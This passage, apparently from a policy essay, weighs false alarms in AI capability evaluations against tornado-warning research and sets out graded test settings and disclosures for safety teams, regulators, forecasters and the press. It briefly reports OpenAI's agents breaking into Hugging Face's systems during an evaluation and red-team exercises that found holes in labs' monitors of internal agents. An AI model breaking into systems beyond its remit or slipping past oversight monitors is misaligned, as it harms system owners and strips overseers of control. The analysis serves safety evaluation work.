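OpenAI took these measures partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI says the break-in and the first evidence about Astra together led it to slow down, so the delays can't all be attributed to the alarm about Astra. Even if that alarm had been false, the measures wouldn't have been a complete waste, because OpenAI needed better containment anyway.

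Early alarms also burden customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities at first. OpenAI warned everyone else that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

OpenAI could settle the question in under a month because a working attack on a real browser is proof. In biology, there is no equally quick and safe proof. Automated research falls in between. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and couldn't determine how much the company's progress had sped up. A company that raises a precautionary alarm about automated research should therefore expect to keep its restrictions in place for months, and may never get an answer as clear as OpenAI's.

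### What false alarms do to people's responses

The direct costs in these cases were bearable. The larger worry is that people will stop heeding warnings. The best evidence for this effect comes from weather warnings, where false alarms are common and researchers can measure the consequences.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression to compare US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that similar tornadoes did more harm in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. When this share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. Giving people more time to prepare reduced casualties by about as much. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives simply by issuing more warnings and accepting more false ones, or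 by issuing fewer warnings to avoid false ones.

The study measured casualties, so it can't show that people ignored warnings because of earlier false alarms. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the regression missed. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this explanation more directly in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. A decision aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt proved unnecessary.

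Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. A decision aid with very few false alarms misses more freezing nights. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

Later surveys found less cause for concern. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in four rounds. The paper puts the share of US tornado warnings that are false alarms at about 75 percent, but residents thought the share was lower. The actual share in a resident's county didn't predict how common the resident thought false alarms were, or whether they would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely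 to take shelter.

That survey relied on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when the siren sounds. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) also found that people's beliefs about false alarms didn't match their county's actual record. But people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The effect therefore probably exists but is too small or too dependent on local conditions to appear in every study.

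In the earlier worked example, 79 percent of the generous test's flags were false, close to the 75 percent for tornado warnings. Many people still respond to tornado warnings, so a warning system can keep some credibility even when most of its alarms are false. None of these studies gives a value for d, the loss of compliance from each false alarm in the credibility formula.

AI warnings also differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make d larger. Tornado warnings come from a public agency that sells nothing, last less than an hour, and take little effort to follow. People can see afterwards whether the storm came. Warnings about AI often come from companies that profit when their products seem powerful. They can last for years, and outsiders often can't check them.

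### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, suggested at a New York Times conference in 2024 that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because people were starting to discount their warnings as companies kept releasing systems and the world didn't end. Critics can point to some proposals that haven't held up well. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed audits and a commitment to pause development for a category of models that started at 10²³ computing operations in training. Meta had already published a model trained with more operations than that in the summer of that year.

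A proposed size threshold for models is a precaution, like requiring smoke detectors in every building, not a prediction that a model of that size will cause a disaster. But once harmless models have passed the threshold, it looks like a failed prediction to most people, and the next threshold becomes harder to defend.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a sharper accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, where he describes the companies' routine as "Scare, hype, release." Some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later founded Anthropic, which in April 2026 declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking abilities. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that this was the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had judged a model too dangerous to release.

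A company's sincerity can't be judged only from the fact that it raised an alarm, attracted attention and released the model later, because a company that honestly withholds a model until its safeguards are ready will do the same. Whether the evidence offered with the alarm holds up is a better test, and the two cases differ on it.

OpenAI supported its warning about GPT-2 with samples of text, while Anthropic supported its warning about Mythos Preview with specific flaws that the software's maintainers could check, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, who said, independently of Anthropic, that AI-written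 security reports had recently changed from amusing rubbish to real findings.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus replies that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He may be right that Anthropic overstated the model's lead, but that error would give little reason to ignore warnings about the trend. Five months later, OpenAI found that Astra could attack hardened systems too.

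### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that early warnings about a growing danger will usually look wrong. He imagines a doctor whose patient is trying an untested drug. The doctor warns against 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, and each time the patient is fine. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had claimed only that a fatal dose existed and that the patient was getting closer to it.

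Alexander shows how much trust such a warning should lose. Suppose you think it equally likely that a cautious forecaster is right, who says each new model has a probability q of causing a disaster, or that an optimist is right, who says the probability is zero. After n models cause no disaster, the weight you should still give the cautious forecaster is

$$w_n = \frac{(1-q)^n}{1+(1-q)^n}.$$

| Forecaster's stated chance of disaster per model | Weight after 3 safe models | Weight after 10 safe models |
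|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Someone who gives each new model a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster should lose hardly any credibility if ten models cause none, while someone who gives each a 90 percent chance should lose nearly all of it after three.

A rising danger strengthens Alexander's point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cautious forecaster puts the danger from the first model at 1 percent and doubles it for each later model. You start out giving equal weight to this forecaster and to one who sees no danger, so your own estimate is 0.5 percent. The first five models then prove safe. The cautious forecaster would have given that a 72 percent chance, so you should still give their view a weight of about 42 percent. They put the danger from the sixth model at 32 percent, so after five warnings with no harm, your own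 estimate should have risen to about 13 percent.

Alexander also says the reply fails when there is no reason to think the danger is growing. If someone predicts before every election that the winners will become dictators, for example, listeners can reasonably lose patience. For AI research, METR's time horizons and its measurements at Anthropic are good evidence of a real upward trend. The reply also works only for people who stated modest probabilities, not for those who said that a particular model would certainly bring disaster.

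His argument is about how people should respond to repeated warnings, but the weather studies are about how people do respond, and many won't keep track of the probabilities. Even if he is right, the money and time spent on each unnecessary precaution are still lost. A company with a sound forecast can still be too cautious if it halts work for a long time whenever it sees a 2 percent chance of danger and the harm it fears isn't large enough to justify the cost.

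### Anthropic's pause pledge

Thresholds can also lose credibility when a company loosens them as its models approach them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's original promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic now planned to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which summarises a TIME report.

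Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause achieves little. As GovAI summarises it, Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every leading developer and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The models of competition between labs described earlier partly support this argument. Anthropic also cited slow progress by governments and a political shift towards competition and economic growth.

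Its other reason was the uncertainty in biology. A policy built on thresholds works best when a company can tell whether a model has crossed one, and Anthropic had found that it often couldn't. But the old policy already required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards whenever it couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. That is why Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 before it was certain the model needed them.

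Critics' best argument is that Anthropic kept its rule about doubtful cases while the burden was manageable, and gave up its commitment to pause before it had to act on it. At ASL-3, following the rule meant some extra computing, some blocked questions and a good deal of security work, which Anthropic accepted. The next levels would have demanded far more and might have required a pause.

The timing adds to the suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research. It conceded that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult", and that its judgments were more subjective than it would like. Reviewing the model's system card, Mowshowitz agreed with its release but thought that Anthropic's process for making such decisions was breaking down. The UK's AI Security Institute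 had only three working days to test an early version.

Critics had made similar complaints when Anthropic launched Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of retreating from earlier promises even as it introduced stronger safeguards. Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft of the 2026 policy, criticized the state of the science as much as Anthropic. He took the policy as a sign that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

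Dropping a promise openly has some advantages over breaking it later. A pledge that a company won't keep gives outsiders false confidence, and governments that believe it may put off making their own rules. Anthropic can also still slow down without its old pledge, as it did when it delayed its next model this autumn. OpenAI's August pause likewise went beyond what its framework covered, and the company said it would revise the framework as a result.

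People outside a company can't plan around restraint that the company may not exercise. They can see only what it does when it reaches a threshold. After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, they could see that training had stopped, that customers had less access and that both changes had hurt the company. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had crossed its own threshold for automated research, it announced no response. Someone who watched both companies might reasonably treat OpenAI's next alarm as a warning and Anthropic's as a progress report, even if Anthropic's were more serious.

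## Choosing test settings for different audiences

A developer's safety team, a regulator, a forecaster and a newspaper can all see the same test result but have different decisions to make. METR, GovAI and others have published advice on how to draw out a model's abilities and what evaluators should disclose. The default setting suggested for each audience is an inference from that advice and from the consequences of underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities, so someone who weighs those consequences differently may reasonably choose another setting.

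### The developer's safety team

Before staff start using a new model for research, a safety team has to decide which safeguards it needs. The team can't wait until the model's release to decide, because companies often use new models internally first, according to CSET's workshop report *When AI Builds AI*.

For this team, missing a capability is usually worse than overestimating one, because the team can lift an unnecessary restriction within weeks but can't recover stolen weights. Its default test should therefore give the agent the best tools the company has, as much compute as engineers would give it, automatic scores, and days or weeks to work. The team should also test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It should test hints that contain the research idea in a separate run, because they can make the result less informative.

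METR's elicitation guidelines recommend measuring a model's abilities after some further improvement, since people may later fine-tune it or prompt it better. Evaluators first try basic elicitation, then look at how the model fails and work on those failures to see what performance is within reach. This account comes from PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, an automated summary. But METR doesn't want the most pessimistic estimate possible. It describes its example protocol as an attempt to avoid being "overly conservative" (METR, 2024).

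Dropping failed runs can also make a team overestimate an agent's ability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 20 runs. The team blames broken test software for 8 of the 14 failures and drops those runs, which raises the success rate from 30 to 50 percent. If the agent was at fault in four of the eight, the correct rate is 6 out of 16, or 38 percent. METR warns of this kind of overestimate in its guide to testing autonomous abilities. The team should report the result both before and after it drops any runs.

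A report of the test result should also include the time, compute, tools and hints the agent had, the elicitation methods the team tried, and the safeguards the result triggers. A test score doesn't measure how much the company already relies on AI. To measure that, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how fast they are automating safety research and capabilities research, and track how automation affects human oversight. They say lists of what AI systems have permission to do are among the easiest measures to start with.

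### Outside evaluators and regulators

An outside evaluator checks whether a developer's claims about its model are correct. Because other people will rely on the evaluator's answer, wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than wrongly flagging a safe one. The evaluator should therefore have at least the affordances the developer used in its own generous test, and be free to add more.

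A false alarm can do more damage when a regulator acts on it, because a binding rule can delay every company at once and take years to repeal. A regulator could therefore respond to a positive result under generous test settings by demanding data, inspections and a retest, and restrict research only after a positive result under the company's own working conditions.

Policy groups also distinguish preparation from restriction. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank IFP, finds that some preparation is warranted despite substantial uncertainty. One reason is that disruption from AI could provoke a political backlash and lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Preparing too little could therefore result in the excessive restrictions a regulator wanted to avoid. CSET's workshop report also calls for preparation now,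 because automated research could become "a potential source of major strategic surprise".

Outsiders can't reproduce a company's working conditions with ordinary access to its model. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's. These evaluators would assess the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate problems. If progress keeps accelerating, three months is a long time to wait, so evaluators also need a way to raise an alarm between reports.

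GovAI wants these assessments to cover at least monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also includes how much automation speeds up capability growth inside the company, which an evaluator of automated research needs to cover.

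Readers of an outside review need to know what the reviewers saw and who could change the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) put this at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

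The terms on disclosing redactions described earlier come from METR's approach to transparency, published in October 2026. METR applied them in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also gave separate verdicts on the danger and on the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Evaluators should also report the two verdicts separately, because if they report only that the risk is low, readers may assume that the company is still below its threshold.

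In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) goes further and doubts that the field is ready for audits. Writing in a personal capacity, she argues that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish evidence so that outsiders can develop standards. Where publication would reveal commercial secrets, governments could use the confidential reporting systems that Chan and colleagues recommend, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals.

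### Forecasters and research planners

Forecasters estimate how fast AI is taking over AI research, and funders and laboratories use those estimates to decide what to work on. Underestimates leave them too little time to prepare, while overestimates draw money and people towards problems still years away. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, notes that significant disagreement remains despite some progress in measuring AI's ability to do this research.

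Forecasters shouldn't choose a generous test to be on the safe side, because planners can allow for caution themselves. Suppose each unit of underestimation costs a planner u and each unit of overestimation costs o. The best single figure to plan for is then the one that the true value has a probability of

$$\frac{u}{u+o}$$

of falling below. If underestimation is three times as costly, the planner should prepare for a pace that has only a 25 percent chance of being too low. If the forecaster has already inflated the estimate, the planner will count the same caution twice.

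The default for forecasting should be a realistic setting that stays the same from one model to the next. Suppose agents' time horizons double in four months, but evaluators also triple the compute budget, which doubles the measured horizon again, so that it quadruples overall. A forecaster who overlooks the new budget will conclude that horizons double every two months instead of every four. Evaluators who improve their setup should also run older models in the new one.

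Forecasters also need the full range of uncertainty. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Even a perfect test of how well AI does research independently could mislead a forecaster. The forum post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that companies can speed up research without automating all of it, so agents' performance on whole projects is a poor guide to a company's pace. METR's findings at Anthropic support this, but the title goes too far. A test of whole projects does show how close a company is to replacing its researchers, and replacing them could speed up its research much more. Forecasters should publish that result alongside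 measurements of the company's actual pace, since neither can substitute for the other.

### The press and the public

Members of the public have to decide how much to trust AI companies and what to ask of their governments. They rarely need to respond to a single test, and they can't adjust a score for hints or extra compute. An exaggerated claim therefore probably harms them more than a slightly understated one, because it can make them trust an unreliable product or ignore a later warning. A real danger still requires a public warning, but the company can state the probability instead of presenting a score obtained with hints or extra compute as though it described ordinary use.

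In public statements, a company should give the realistic result first and the generous one in the same sentence. It should also state what the agent did, what help it had, and whether anyone outside the company checked the result.

Readers can easily misunderstand even a careful result, such as METR's first time-horizon study. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that people widely took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. According to the article, the study had little bearing on that prediction and was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

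News coverage changed METR's November findings in a similar way. Rodriguez's article had the heading "AI is now building AI twice as fast", although METR's result concerned how fast Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks. The article gave this limit and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 further down. The Indian Express reported that progress had doubled and that staff felt 12 times as productive, but these figures measure very different things.

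Journalists can include the limits of the evidence in a short news story. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* specified the kind of task METR had measured, and reported both Anthropic's redactions and the disagreement within METR's team.

### One test or two?

A company can serve all these audiences by running both tests and reporting the results side by side. How much the second test improves the company's own decision depends on what the company can do when the results disagree.

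In the earlier worked example, 10 percent of systems were dangerous, and missing one was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The expected loss was 0.46 with the generous test and 0.845 with the realistic one. Suppose the company runs both tests and their errors are independent. If it restricts a system only when both tests flag it, it misses 43 of 100 dangerous systems, and its expected loss rises to 0.88. If it restricts a system when either test flags it, the loss is 0.43, only slightly lower than with the generous test alone.

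A graded response works better. When the generous test flags an agent, the company applies light precautions, such as detailed logs and human review of the agent's changes to training code. These precautions add a loss of 0.2 if the agent is safe. If it is dangerous, they cut the loss by 80 percent, from 20 to 4. The company adds full restrictions only if the realistic test also flags the agent.

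| Test results | Dangerous systems, of 100 | Safe systems, of 900 | Response | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous test clear | 5 | 540 | None | 5 × 20 = 100 |
| Generous flag, realistic clear | 38 | 342 | Light precautions | 38 × 4 + 342 × 0.2 = 220.4 |
| Both flag | 57 | 18 | Full restrictions | 18 × 1 = 18 |

The total for 1,000 systems is 338.4, or about 0.34 each. The company fully restricts only 18 safe systems instead of 360.

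Each response also suits the probability that the agent is dangerous. With these costs, waiting is best below 1.2 percent, light precautions are best between 1.2 and 16.7 percent, and full restrictions are best above 16.7 percent. The probability is 0.9 percent when the generous test does not flag the agent, 10 percent when only the generous test flags it, and 76 percent when both tests do.

### What the lower loss depends on

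Let e be the share of the loss that light precautions prevent and c their cost on a safe system. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss of the graded response is

$$L = 0.118 + 0.76(1-e) + 0.342c.$$

If light precautions cost 0.2, they must prevent at least 64 percent of the loss to be better for the company than fully restricting every agent that the generous test flags. If they prevent 80 percent, they remain the better choice up to a cost of about 0.56.

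Nobody has measured e for automated research, and two security exercises give reason to doubt an optimistic value. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic, reported in March, also found several. The companies can fix these vulnerabilities, but a capable agent might find others.

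The assumption that the tests err independently matters much less. The same quirk could easily cause both tests to err, but the expected loss stays between 0.31 and 0.37 however much their errors overlap.

The size of the harm matters more. If a missed capability is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm, light precautions prevent too little of the harm, and the company should fully restrict an agent as soon as the generous test flags it. So people who expect a single miss to be catastrophic have good reason to reject the graded response.

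People who worry mainly about lost credibility have more reason to favor the graded response. In the earlier case where each false alarm cuts the response to a later true warning by 50 percentage points, the expected loss was 2.26 with the generous test and 1.07 with the realistic one. The graded response lowers it to 0.43 if only full restrictions reduce trust, or to 0.77 if light precautions also reduce trust in proportion to the loss they cause.

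### Objections to the two settings

A generous test that flags every system gives no information about any of them. The graded response then means applying light precautions to every system and using the realistic test to decide on full restrictions. In the example, this gives an expected loss of 0.38, only slightly worse than 0.34, so most of the improvement comes from combining light precautions with a realistic test. A company whose agents all pass its generous test should stop paying for it, keep the light precautions and spend the money on harder tasks.

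A "realistic" setting may also provide fewer resources than a developer gives its own agents. Evaluators might allow an agent eight hours and one chip, while the company's engineers run it for a week on hundreds of chips. Suppose the realistic test then catches only 30 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe ones. Used alone, the test has an expected loss of 1.42, compared with 0.9 for restricting every system without a test. In the graded response, the loss rises to only 0.44 because the light precautions still cover most of the dangerous systems the test misses.

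It is better to base the realistic setting on records of how staff use agents. Evaluators could match the time and compute of the largest tenth of the company's agent runs, and update the setting as those runs grow. For a leading developer, the realistic setting may then have as much compute as the generous one and differ mainly in lacking hints and automatic scores.

Some headlines will carry only the higher number, whatever the company does. The company can make this less likely by putting both numbers in its opening sentence, but it shouldn't withhold the higher one. If that number leaked later, people would reasonably suspect that the company had hidden a danger, and outside evaluators need it to check whether the precautions are adequate.

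The hardest objection to answer is that developers choose the settings for tests of their own models. A company that wants to stay below its threshold can give an agent too little time, and one that wants to impress investors can publish the run with the most generous settings. Side-by-side reporting doesn't prevent this, since the company could choose two settings that suit it. The company should therefore write down both settings and the pass marks before testing, and let an outside evaluator change them.

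That evaluator also has to be independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

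Evaluators' right to publish also varies. Anthropic has three levels of outside access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators at the lowest level need the company's permission to publish, but those at the middle level don't. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level. A clear result deserves less weight if the company chose the settings, paid the evaluator and could have stopped publication.

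### One result, written for two audiences

Suppose an agent attempts 20 research problems once in each setting. It solves 14 in the generous setting and 3 in the realistic one. The company had set a pass mark of 10 for both. It could write to its safety team:

> We ran the agent once on each of 20 research problems in each of two settings. In the generous setting, it had three days, 64 chips, hints and automatic scores, and it solved 14 problems (70 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 46 to 88 percent). In the realistic setting, it had the same time and chips and our engineers' usual tools, but no hints or scores, and it solved 3 (15 percent, with an interval of 3 to 38 percent). Before the test, we set a pass mark of 10 problems for both settings. We read every transcript, found no cheating and discarded no runs. Because the agent passed in the generous setting, starting today we will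 log all its work and have a person review its changes to training code. It did not pass in the realistic setting, so we are not restricting its use further. We have not measured how much it speeds up our research. We will retest it in six weeks, or sooner if engineers give it more compute or better tools.

And to the press:

> Our new AI agent solved 3 of 20 research problems under the conditions our engineers would use it in, and 14 when we also gave it hints and instant scores. We don't yet know how much it speeds up our research. As a precaution, we are recording all its work, and a person checks any change it makes to the code that trains our models. We chose the test conditions ourselves, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. We will test the agent again in six weeks and publish what we find.
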